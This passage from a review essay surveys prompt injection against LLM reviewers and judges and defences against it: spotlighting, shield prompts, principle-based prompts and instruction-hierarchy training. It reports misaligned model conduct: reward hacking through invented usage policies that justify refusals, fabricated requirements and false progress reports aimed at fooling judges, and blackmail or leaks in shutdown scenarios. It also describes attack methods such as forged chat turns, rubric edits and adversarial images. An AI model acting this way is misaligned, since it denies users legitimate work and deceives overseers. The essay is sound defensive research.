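Counting only papers with low original scores avoids a problem with simpler tests, which can't show that an attack works if the reviewer already approves nearly every paper. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections could push acceptance to 100%, but also that many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without any injection. *Publish to Perish* (2025) gave GPT-4o two rejected papers with a hidden prompt of the kind found in real manuscripts. The prompt had no clear effect,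 because the model already praised both papers without it.

A model's resistance to an open order is also weak evidence that it will resist redefinition. The clearest case of a judge accepting a false definition came from a training run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to earn high scores from model judges. After enough training, one Llama-3.1-8B model learned to refuse the user's request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and praise its own refusal. Its judge during training was a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B model, but gpt-oss-120b, a stronger judge used to evaluate the trained models, also gave these answers high scores. It still did so after the researchers rewrote its prompt specifically to prevent this.

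Another version of the model, trained on pairwise comparisons of its answers, added requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. Nobody designed this tactic; the model learned it because it was rewarded in training. GPT-4.1, judging the answers on a public benchmark called Arena-Hard, tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own and to mark down the competing answer for missing them. The small model scored 90.8% on creative writing, behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

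*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that WebArena, a test for web agents, puts the agent's answer and the rubric in the judge's prompt with nothing to separate them, so an agent can easily write an answer that looks like part of the rubric. Text that contains no instructions can also mislead judges. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote only the reasoning that agents had given for their actions, across 800 records of web tasks, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The rewrites, which included false reports of progress, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%.

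An attacker who can edit the rubric doesn't need to hide anything in the answers. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that natural-looking edits to a rubric could shift a judge's preferences in a chosen subject area while its results on standard benchmarks held steady. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports accuracy losses of up to 27.9% in the targeted area. The foundation would face the same risk if someone could quietly edit the file that holds its four steps.

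*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. It reversed the meaning of rubric criteria for medical conversations and left everything else unchanged. The judge should have reversed its verdict each time, but it did so in only 16.8% of cases with answers from a Gemma model and 32.2% of those with answers from a Llama model. Such a judge may be hard to attack by changing a definition, but only because it isn't applying the definitions. The criteria attack may have succeeded where these reversals failed because it supplied the conclusion along with the criterion.

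### Hidden meta-instructions in images

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, use "meta-instruction" in a narrower sense. They mean a subtle change to an image's pixels that steers how a model interprets the image. The change δ has to satisfy two tests at once:

α(θ(p, x + δ), z) = 1 and β(p, x, θ(p, x + δ)) = 1

Here θ(p, x + δ) is the model's answer to question p about the altered image. The first test, α, is whether the answer has the property z that the attacker wants, such as a positive tone or a political slant. The second, β, is whether it still properly answers the question about the original image x. For example, the model could describe an altered chart of a falling share price accurately but interpret it optimistically.

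To make such an image, the researchers had ChatGPT write questions about it and answers with the desired slant. They then adjusted the pixels, within a fixed limit, until the target model tended to give those answers. They tested twelve objectives on three open models. On MiniGPT-4, the share of positive answers rose from 18% to 44%, and the share in Spanish from 0% to 80%. Some objectives had little effect, such as negative answers on LLaVA, which rose from 3% to 5%. Images made for MiniGPT-4 also had little effect on GPT-4o, where positive answers fell from 28% to 23%.

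Such an image contains no sentence for a filter to find, so it is not an instruction in the ordinary sense. Its effect is closest to redefinition, since it shifts the standard for answering the user's question without changing the question. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) found that changing only a paper's figures could mislead AI reviewers. Grant applications also contain charts, so they may be open to the same attack.

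### Replacing the reasoner

An attacker can also try to change who applies the rules without changing the rules themselves. In persona replacement, the injected text gives the model a character to play, with its own history, motives and loyalties. An applicant might ask the reviewer to respond as a retired mentor who has never turned away a promising project. All four steps still apply, but the model carries them out as a lenient character. Persona replacement is a meta-instruction in the strict sense only if the description also specifies which instructions the character obeys.

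Posters on AI forums have made much larger claims with little measurement to support them, including that an elaborate persona can overwrite a model's values and make it reject commands from its own developers. Dramatic excerpts from conversations don't establish a success rate without named models, a count of trials and a comparison prompt, even if the poster says the effect is fully reproducible. A simpler explanation for the excerpts is that a model playing a rebellious character will write rebellious lines, including lines announcing that it has escaped its instructions.

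A useful test would give a model the same applications with and without the persona, and count how often it skipped a check or changed a score. Rashidi's trial comes closest to a controlled result here, but it tested an injection that announced a new operating mode rather than a persona.

### Hard cases

Many meta-instructions are legitimate. For example, the programme officer might tell the model to skip step two for applicants whose accounts the foundation has already audited. The model should comply if the officer has the right to change the steps. Under OpenAI's ranking, the officer doesn't automatically have that right, because the steps are in the system prompt, which has developer privilege, and the officer may be typing as a user. The developer would have to specify in the framework which steps an officer can change.

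To cancel a step, the officer also has to say so explicitly. According to thezvi's summary of the rules in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an explicit instruction overrides an implicit one at the same level of authority, even if the implicit one came later. Even if the officer had the same authority as the author of the steps, a passing remark that the accounts "look fine" would not cancel an explicit step.

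A document can also quote a meta-instruction without issuing one. An applicant for funding to study prompt injection might include an example of an attack. A filter that looks for override phrases would flag this honest application, and a model that obeyed the example would carry out an injection nobody intended. Under OpenAI's rules, quoted text has no authority by default. This rule dates from the first Model Spec, published in 2024, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In the grant review, the quotation marks make little difference because the whole application is untrusted.

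A style guide in a file is a harder case because the user wants the model to follow it. Suppose the officer asks for reviews that follow the foundation's house style and attaches the guide. A rule that the guide overrides other style guides is a legitimate reordering meta-instruction. But a line defining "evidence of impact" to include projected results is outside what the officer delegated, whoever put it there. Gong and colleagues draw a similar boundary, under which outside content can guide how a model does a task but can't by itself authorise a departure from what the user and the system prompt asked for.

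Some ordinary style rules fall on that boundary. Many guides tell writers to be confident and avoid hedging, and a model that took this literally would leave out step four, the statement of uncertainty. Under the privilege ranking, the model can state the uncertainty, as the framework requires, in the plain, direct sentences the guide recommends.

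## The view that a well-built prompt can protect itself

The foundation's staff rent their model, so they can't retrain it, and they may have no programmer to build controls around it. But they can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon. For many developers this is the only defence available. It costs almost nothing, takes effect immediately and can be kept with the framework if the foundation changes supplier. Anyone can inspect it, so a board member can read the prompt and object to a line, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

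A more ambitious argument is that a coherent prompt could resist attacks nobody has invented yet, if models can apply a stated purpose to cases the prompt's author didn't foresee. A list of separate rules covers only the cases its author thought of, so an attacker looks for one the author missed. A few principles that explain one another might cover the rest. Suppose the foundation's prompt explained that step two exists because applicants have a reason to overstate their results. An applicant's signed statement would then plainly fail as evidence, even though no rule excludes it.

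### Warnings, reminders and repetition

The simplest protective wording warns the model that the coming text may contain instructions and tells it not to follow them. This relies on the model recognising such instructions and giving the warning more weight. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested a warning on synthetic documents containing an instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. The warning made almost no difference to the attack success rate on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but adding examples of how to handle an injection cut the rate to below 5%. Hines and colleagues distrust this figure because the examples and the test attacks reflect the same limited knowledge of how attackers work.

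Sandwiching repeats the task after the untrusted text, so the foundation's four steps would appear before and after each application. It relies on models giving extra weight to what they read last. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment that supports this assumption. Repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brought compliance back to between 90% and 100%, though no attacker was involved. But sandwiching made little difference against the false criteria in Liu, Tang and Tung's experiments.

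### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues propose spotlighting, which changes untrusted text to show the model where it came from. In one version, delimiting, the software puts special symbols around the text and the prompt explains them. An attacker who learns the symbols can imitate them, so Hines and colleagues advise against relying on delimiting.

Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a symbol, so "The project served forty families" reaches the model as "The^project^served^forty^families". The software can choose a new marker for each request. If it draws k characters from a set of N, an attacker's guess succeeds with probability 1/Nᵏ.

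Encoding converts the whole application into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. A simple letter-substitution cipher would be a bad choice, because an applicant could write gibberish that the software would encode into a readable instruction.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised documents, datamarking cut the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking did not hurt performance on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo perform much worse, though GPT-4 still performed well. The experiment counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply, so it would not have detected an attack that only made the model skip one step of a review.

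Hines and colleagues suspect that marking works by making the boundary between sources clearer, but say they don't really know. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests a different cause. The defenders inserted a special token every eight characters in incoming emails. Their ablation studies, which vary parts of a method to see what matters, suggested that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger an injection. If so, it would probably do little against a false definition of "evidence", which needs no such phrase.

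### Using attack techniques as defences

An attacker and a defender both want a model to drop one instruction and follow another. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques*, therefore added attack techniques to the developer's own text. If I is the original instruction, D the honest data, P the malicious addition and S a "shield prompt", the defence aims for

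M(I ⊕ D ⊕ P ⊕ S ⊕ I) = Rᵇ

where M is the model and Rᵇ is the normal answer. This is sandwiching with a shield in front of the repeated task. In the "ignore" version, the shield is the kind of order to disregard earlier instructions that attackers use. Another version adds a fake reply, so that the injected task looks finished. The most elaborate one forges two turns of conversation in the model's own chat template. In the first, the assistant reports an injection and asks which instruction to trust. In the second, the user confirms the original task.

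The table gives attack success rates on 208 test items for a direct injection that combined several known techniques.

| Defence | Qwen2-7B | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 87.5% | 100.0% |
| Warning | 100.0% | 71.6% | 42.8% |
| Reminder | 100.0% | 26.9% | 82.7% |
| Delimiters | 98.6% | 77.4% | 99.5% |
| Spotlighting | 99.5% | 71.2% | 68.8% |
| Sandwiching | 67.8% | 42.3% | 38.0% |
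| "Ignore" shield | 16.3% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

The shield did best on every model, and in a separate test it did not reduce accuracy on ordinary questions. The effects of the other defences varied widely between models. A reminder helped GPT-3.5-Turbo a great deal but did not help Qwen2. Developers can use the same prompt with any model, but they have to test it again on each one.

With spotlighting in place, the combined attack succeeded 71.2% of the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, far above the 3.1% that Hines and colleagues measured. The combined attack was more elaborate than their keyword attack, the tasks differed, and the two teams may have marked the text differently. A low success rate for one set of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop another set.

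Chen and colleagues also tried an attack that forged turns in the model's real chat template. It succeeded at least 98% of the time against three small undefended models and 2% to 17% of the time against the most elaborate shield. GCG and AutoDAN, two methods that search automatically for effective attack text, succeeded about 10% of the time against that shield on one model. These results don't show how the shield would perform against an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it. Attacks adapted to sandwiching and spotlighting succeed far more often than static tests suggest. The shield also depends on the model treating forged turns as real, so a model trained to recognise an attacker's forgeries might ignore the developer's too.

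### Rules against changing the rules

A framework can include a rule that nothing later may change it. The warning that barely affected GPT-3.5-Turbo included such a rule, telling the model not to change its goals or task in response to the document. The rule is itself a meta-instruction, in the same stream of text as the instructions it has to override. It may help in borderline cases. But if the model doesn't already give the framework priority over the application, there is no particular reason to expect it to give this rule priority.

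The rule, taken literally, would also stop the programme officer from legitimately waiving step two, so it needs an exception for changes the developer has authorised. Even then, it might not stop an applicant from redefining "evidence", because a redefinition doesn't openly ask for a change.

### Principles as a global constraint

Independent writers on AI forums have taken the coherence argument furthest. One proposal holds that ordinary rules stabilise a model only locally, whereas a fixed set of principles, or axioms, in the system prompt could constrain its interpretation of everything it reads. The proposal includes a measure of how much a disturbance changes the model's output:

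R = E[ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ P(· | x + δx) ) ]

P(· | x) is the probability of each possible answer to prompt x, δx is a disturbance such as an added note, and E is the average over many disturbances. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ more. The proposal calls R "interpretive robustness", although a higher value means the output was easier to disturb.

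Suppose a note raises the probability that the reviewer recommends funding from 10% to 50%. Considering only that decision, the divergence is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.37

The result would be the same if the addition were a set of audited accounts that justified the change. A prompt that made the reviewer reject everybody would score a perfect zero. The measure therefore can't distinguish a stable framework from one that ignores good evidence.

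The proposal reports no experiments, though its author recognises the need to separate the effect of the principles from that of an ordinary or longer prompt. One of the sample principles, to reconcile contradictory information instead of filtering it out, could help an attacker. If a note contradicts the rubric, the reviewer should discard the note rather than look for a compromise.

Fortin-Dominguez and Fortin-Dominguez have results for the Foundation Alignment Seed, a 9,917-character text that they put before a model's existing system prompt. It sets up "What IS true" as an external reference point above all the model's goals, and adds six principles about truth, harm, love and legitimate boundaries. They believe it restructures the model's goals so that self-preservation no longer competes with truth.

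They tested it on Anthropic's agentic misalignment benchmark, where a model facing shutdown can blackmail someone, leak documents or cause a death. With standard prompts, GPT-4o acted harmfully in 4.1% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 47.9% and Claude Opus 4.1 in 51.1%. With the seed, they report no harmful acts motivated by self-preservation in 4,312 scenarios, although their counts for the three models add up to only 3,312.

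The zero also depends on how the researchers classified motives. An automated classifier flagged 158 of the seeded responses as harmful, but a manual review relabelled them all as ethical. In 85 of these, Gemini privately confronted an executive about an affair, and in 44 it disclosed confidential information. The researchers regard such acts as counselling or whistleblowing. For the foundation, a reviewer that leaked an application would still have breached confidentiality, even if it acted on principle. Still, the automated classifier flagged only 9.0% of Gemini's seeded responses, 0.5% of GPT-4o's and 5.1% of Claude's, so the seed probably changed the models' behaviour.

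It isn't clear that the philosophy was responsible. The seed includes an explicit principle that self-preservation is not primary, and one plain sentence to that effect might have worked as well. The paper acknowledges that it tested neither a simpler prompt nor the seed's separate parts. The control was the standard prompt, without added text to match the seed's length. The pressure came from fixed scenarios, none of which was written to attack the seed.

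Wei argues more directly against rules. The Xinxue framework, a prompt of about 3,000 Chinese characters, draws on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that moral knowledge is innate. In Wei's view, models have absorbed something similar from human writing, and a prompt should activate this judgement instead of adding prohibitions whose limits an attacker can find. Removing fixed prohibitions and safety scores reportedly made the defence stronger.

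Wei tested the framework by having a second model attack it with known jailbreak strategies. The attacks failed in all 32 conversations that used gradual escalation and all 9 that used classical Chinese. A defence that fails in one conversation out of 14 would still have about a 5% chance of holding in all 41. The method also includes asking the model for a "failure summary" after a successful jailbreak and adding it to the prompt, so the reported jailbreak rate of about zero may not cover every attack during development.

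Wei compared the framework with Kimi and Claude Opus 4.6 running without it, but not with an ordinary prompt of equal length. Removing the role card, background material and failure summaries did not weaken the defence, but every version kept the core text. The attacking model could change its strategy from turn to turn, and Wei knew exactly how the framework worked, so this test was harder than the one the seed received. But Wei designed both sides, carried the messages between them and could intervene at any point, and no independent attacker took part.

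These attacks were jailbreaks, so the models' existing safety training may have helped. Moral judgement could plausibly lead a model to refuse to help someone track a former partner, but it is less useful for deciding whether a grant reviewer should accept projected results as evidence.

### Obedience without an attacker

Models often fail to follow a long system prompt even when nobody attacks it. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took the prompt for a choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 guardrails, each requiring specific text under a specific condition. The test contained no hostile messages or conflicting instructions. Across five models, the pass rate fell towards zero as more guardrails were added, although the reasoning model o3-mini did comparatively well. The real system prompts the researchers collected averaged 5.1 guardrails.

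In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 10 to 160 rules on matters such as word counts and required words. By 80 rules, no model gave any answer that obeyed them all. The models could still have followed most of the rules. If a model follows each rule independently with probability 0.95, it follows all 80 with probability 0.95⁸⁰, which is less than 2%.

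*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) also describes a multiplicative decline, and reports that all 15 models tested became unreliable beyond five or six constraints. The limit depends on the type of rule. Kutomanov found that GPT-4o mini, one of the models in Mu and colleagues' test, could handle about 37 word-replacement rules while getting 95% of the replacements right.

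An operator may not notice these failures. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) gives an example in which a model broke four of eight instructions without any error message. It attributes such failures to interference between instructions, and reports that rewriting the prompt helped smaller models but was unnecessary for the best ones.

Adding a protective rule for every new attack could therefore weaken the rest of the framework. This fits Wei's report that the defence improved with fewer prohibitions, and it supports using a framework as short as the foundation's. Moving rules into the system prompt does not reliably help. Eliav found that, with 160 rules, this placement helped two models, hurt two and made no difference to one.

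Long conversations cause a related problem, called instruction drift. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a model talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to always answer in French and one to be joyful. At each round, they asked one copy a test question and used a short program to score how well the answer followed that copy's prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its prompt within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it could infer only from the conversation.

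Li and colleagues suggest that attention decay is partly responsible. When a model generates a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the text so far. The system prompt's share is

π(t) = Σᵢ α(t, i)

where α(t, i) is the weight on token i when the model generates the token at position t, and the sum covers the system prompt's tokens. In a smaller Llama model, this share stayed nearly constant within a turn but fell sharply between turns. That shows decay and drift occurring together, not that one causes the other. Artificially increasing the prompt's share reduced drift in Li and colleagues' tests, but Mu and colleagues saw little benefit from the same method on their benchmarks.

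*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levels off, and that reminding the model of its goal makes it level off lower. The remaining loss can still be large. Kutomanov's review describes SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that tracks constraints over 50 turns. Accuracy fell by more than 11% with one constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports a gap between recalling constraints and following them, so a reviewer that can recite its four steps isn't necessarily following them. The foundation can avoid most drift by starting a new conversation for each application, but an agent in the middle of a long job can't easily start over.

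### Asking a model to reflect

Some frameworks tell a model to examine its own thinking, to make it harder to mislead. Promptfoo's *Metacognitive Prompting Lowers Resistance*, an entry in a catalogue of model weaknesses, reports that this makes models easier to mislead. The underlying study, *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026), tested a narrower instruction, which was to give a confidence score from 0 to 5. Six models answered yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medicine and hateful posts, then faced up to four rounds of persuasion towards the wrong answer, with this instruction added in one condition.

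Asking for the confidence score lowered average resistance in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, but Mistral 7B's rose by 36.3 points on general-knowledge questions against the basic form of persuasion. A confidence score is a very limited kind of reflection, so the study doesn't show that checking an answer is harmful. It still gives the foundation a reason to test its fourth step, which asks for a similar judgement. Mu and colleagues tried something closer to real checking, in which a model revised its answer to follow the system prompt better, with mixed results.

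The persuasion study also contains evidence for protective wording. An instruction to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o mini's resistance from 60.1% to 95.0%, though Qwen 2.5-7B's rose only from 39.2% to 41.8%. But every argument in the test favoured a wrong answer, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly.

### A fair test

A fair test would compare at least four prompts on the same model: the task alone, the task with the proposed framework, the task with irrelevant text as long as the framework, and the task with an equally long list of plain rules giving the same advice. If the framework beat only the task alone, the cause might be extra length or clearer instructions. Removing one principle at a time would show which ones mattered.

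The model would review the same applications under each prompt. Some would be unaltered, some would contain a hostile note, and some would contain honest new evidence. In other trials, the programme officer would make a legitimate change to the steps. Under a good framework, the model should resist the note but respond properly to the evidence and the officer's change. The notes should include redefinitions and false claims of authority as well as explicit orders. Graders who don't know which prompt produced a review should check its steps as well as its score, using criteria set in advance.

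The researchers would also need about 435 attacked applications per prompt to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 5% from one of 10%, assuming a different set of applications for each prompt and the usual 5% significance level.

Finally, someone outside the project should attack both the framework and the list of plain rules. The attacker should be able to read each prompt, see the resulting reviews and revise the note until it works or a fixed budget runs out. The researchers should report how many attempts each prompt withstood, even if no attack on the framework succeeded, because there is a theoretical argument that no protective prompt can rule out every sufficiently long attack.

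## The view that models can be taught whom to obey

A protective prompt helps only if the model already ranks it above the text that follows, and models acquire that ranking in training. In the grant review, the model is the only component that reads both the four steps and the whole application. Ordinary software can record that a sentence came from an applicant, but it can't determine whether the sentence explains what "participant" means in the applicant's figures or changes what "evidence" means in the foundation's rubric. If each instruction has to be weighed by its source and meaning, only the model can do it.

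Training also has practical advantages. The model maker does the work once, and everyone who builds on the model benefits, including staff who can't write software. The foundation can rewrite its steps without retraining the model, because the model has learned a general rule about sources. An applicant can't edit the model's weights, but an applicant's note can contradict a warning in the prompt, since both are in the same stream of text.

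Willison (2026), a long-standing critic, acknowledged in June that the leading laboratories' training does seem to make injections much harder to pull off. Willison still advised against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker.

### Building examples of conflict

The method comes from OpenAI. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compares language models to an operating system that lets every program control the whole machine. It proposes ranking the system message first, followed by user messages, the model's own output and tool output.

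A model that ignored every lower-ranked instruction would be safe but of little use. Wallace and colleagues therefore separate aligned instructions, which share the goals and rules of the higher-ranked ones, from misaligned instructions, which oppose them or are unrelated to them. If a developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer's request for answers in Spanish is aligned. A demand to sell a car for one dollar is misaligned, and so is a request to explain the equations of fluid flow. The model should ignore a misaligned instruction where it can and otherwise refuse.

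Aligned and misaligned instructions need different training examples. For aligned instructions, a model splits a compound request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into separate instructions. The researchers place these at different levels of the hierarchy and train the model to give the answer it would have given to the original request. For misaligned instructions, they train the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked instruction.

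In some tasks, such as translating or summarising a text, no instruction in the text itself counts as aligned. To get target answers for these tasks, the researchers added a warning to the prompt to treat any instructions in the text as data. They discarded the cases in which GPT-4 judged that the injection had worked anyway, then trained the model on the remaining answers without the warning.

For web browsing, they treated every instruction on a page as misaligned. A second model wrote the injections and earned a reward whenever it confused the target model.

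Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version trained only on ordinary tasks. Robustness improved on all the main tests, by up to 63%. It also improved by up to 34% on attacks they had left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. General ability stayed about the same, but the model refused harmless requests more often on two tests designed to resemble attacks.

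They also tried putting the hierarchy into the system message as plain instructions. Training worked far better, although also giving the trained model this message sometimes helped further. This is direct evidence that training the hierarchy into a model works better than stating it in a prompt, but they tested only one old model and one wording.

OpenAI later used the method in GPT-4o mini. The model still often followed instructions it should have ignored, from user messages in Geng and colleagues' tests and from tool output in Rashidi's.

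### Rewarding the right priority

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, updated the training for OpenAI's newer models, which rank developer messages between system and user messages. They state the priority rule in terms of sets. B₀ is the set of all possible responses, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions from role i, taking the roles in descending order of privilege. At each step,

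Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not

In the grant review, the foundation's prompt requires every review to complete all four steps. If the programme officer asks for bullet points, the model can follow both instructions by completing the four steps in bullet points. If an applicant writes a note asking the model to skip step two, no review can satisfy both instructions, so the note has no effect.

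Redefinition is harder to handle, because the formula requires the meaning of each instruction to be fixed before the model compares them. If the model interprets "evidence" as the foundation meant it, a review based on the applicant's signed statement falls outside the permitted set. But if it takes the definition from the application, the sets overlap and it detects no conflict.

Reinforcement learning is an obvious way to teach the rule, since a program can generate conflicts and reward the model for resolving them correctly. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways this can go wrong. The model may fail because the instructions are too complicated, even if it understands the ranking. A second model acting as judge may reward the wrong answer. The model in training may also learn that refusing everything gets a high score.

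Guo and colleagues designed their tasks around these problems. Each task has a simple higher-ranked rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or answering in a particular data format, and a short program that checks whether the response follows it. Some tasks test for needless refusal. In one, the higher-ranked message contains a password and says it isn't confidential, so a model that refuses to reveal it fails.

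The lower-ranked message is left blank, and an attacking model fills it in during training. The attacker proposes a message, gets feedback on whether it made the current version of the target break the rule, and revises it until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. The target then trains on the final message. As the target improves, the attacks have to improve to keep working.

The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini in this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. The average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows some of the individual results, where higher scores are better.

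| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Developer against user | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| System against developer | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (injection) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Chat answers preferred to o1's | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The perfect score came from a fixed set of attacks. For a harder test, Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attacks, with a bounty for success. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of their tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. The trained model also better resisted an attack that the researchers had kept out of training, in which a fake system message gives the attacker authority.

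The last two rows show small losses, and stricter training could have made the model much less useful. When the researchers removed the tasks that penalize refusal, average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

The training also made protective wording less useful. Sandwiching made GPT-5-Mini more robust but slightly less capable. With GPT-5-Mini-R, the extra measures the researchers tried either added a little robustness with a larger loss of ability or reduced both. A developer who keeps an old sandwich prompt after switching to a better-trained model may therefore lose ability for little gain in robustness.

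A short program can check the training rules, but applying a grant rubric requires judgement. Guo and colleagues found that the training carried over to some tasks that need a model to grade them, including tutoring without revealing the answer. The foundation still can't tell from these tests whether the model would recognise a false definition of "evidence" as a conflict.

Real applications may also need finer rankings. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes five levels, which gives ten pairs that can conflict. Its training objective penalises some violations more than others, so a tool overriding a platform's safety rule counts as a worse failure than a violation between lower levels.

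### Reasoning about priority

Wallace and colleagues trained the model to produce the right answer without first working out which instruction should prevail. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues argue that the model should work this out explicitly, because whether two instructions conflict depends on the context.

They started with an existing set of tasks whose rules a program can check, with the rule in the system message and the task in the user message. Claude 4 Sonnet rewrote half of the user messages to conflict with the rule. In one example, the system message requires at least eight highlighted sections. The user asks for a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal, and the rewrite adds a request to avoid special formatting. The model should write the plan with the highlighting.

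Zheng and colleagues want the model to reject only the conflicting part of what a role asks for. This differs slightly from Guo and colleagues' formula, which, read literally, drops everything the role asks for if any part conflicts. Zheng and colleagues' approach suits the foundation better, since an officer might ask for a shorter review and a skipped step in the same message.

The finished set had 7,192 examples. During training, the system message included a short hint to think about how the two messages relate and to give the system message priority. The model wrote its reasoning and then its answer, and received a reward if the answer passed the original check. The next table gives scores on the conflicting cases in IHEval, a separate test of instruction priority.

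| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and hint | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

Training greatly improved the smaller models. But for the strongest model, reasoning and a three-sentence hint produced nearly all the improvement, and training added only 1.5 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that careful wording helps if the model is capable enough to use it. It doesn't show that the hint would work against an attack, because most of these conflicts are ordinary contradictions.

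On a set of prompt injections from the online game TensorTrust, training reduced the attack success rate from 49.1% to 32.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 11.8% to 6.8% for Qwen3.6. For Phi-4-mini, the rate rose from 39.5% to 57.9%. Its score for helping with legitimate requests also rose, from 33.3% to 71.7%, so some of its earlier resistance may have been a general failure to follow instructions.

Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. By contrast, training Qwen3-8B to copy another model's reasoning and answers achieved similar priority scores but cut its general-knowledge score from about 81% to 68%. Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts fell from 63.5% to 45.3% when Zheng and colleagues removed reasoning from training, and to 54.0% when they removed conflicting examples. The main remaining drawback is that the model has to generate extra text before it answers.

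### Separating instructions from data by format

Another approach teaches the model to distinguish only instructions from data, rather than to rank several sources. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) is modelled on the separate channels that protect databases from SQL injection. Because a language model reads its input as one stream, *StruQ* approximates those channels with special delimiters and training.

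The developer's software supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a front end joins them, marking each part with reserved tokens. Before joining them, the front end deletes any copies of these tokens from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy could bring the two halves of another together. An applicant can therefore write something that resembles a reserved token but can't produce a real one.

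The model also has to learn what the delimiters mean. Chen, Piet and colleagues started with ordinary training examples, each with an instruction p, some data d and a correct response r. They left half unchanged. In about a quarter, they added another example's instruction and data, p′ and d′, to the end of the data:

(p, d, r) becomes (p, d ⊕ p′ ⊕ d′, r)

The correct response is still r, so the model learns to ignore p′. In the remaining quarter, they also inserted a fake delimiter and response before the extra instruction, as an attacker might do to make the first task look finished. They left examples without data unchanged.

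They tested Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The most effective handwritten attack, which used the real delimiters, succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models and never against the defended ones. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models. Attacks that use a program to search for effective text did much better. One of them, GCG, adjusts a string of tokens using the model's own gradients, and it succeeded 58% of the time against the defended Llama and 56% against the defended Mistral. The defence left Llama's score essentially unchanged in a comparison of answer quality and lowered Mistral's from 80.0% to 78.7%.

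*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for the remaining weakness. StruQ trains the model to give the right answer but never shows it which answer to avoid. A model can produce so many texts that making one more likely does little to make a particular bad one less likely. SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers, one to give and one to avoid.

In their example, the instruction is to write a Python function for the task in the data. The data describes a function that determines whether a number is prime, followed by the question "Do dinosaurs exist?" The preferred answer, y₊, is the function. The rejected answer, y₋, is that dinosaurs are extinct. If x is the whole input, the training minimises

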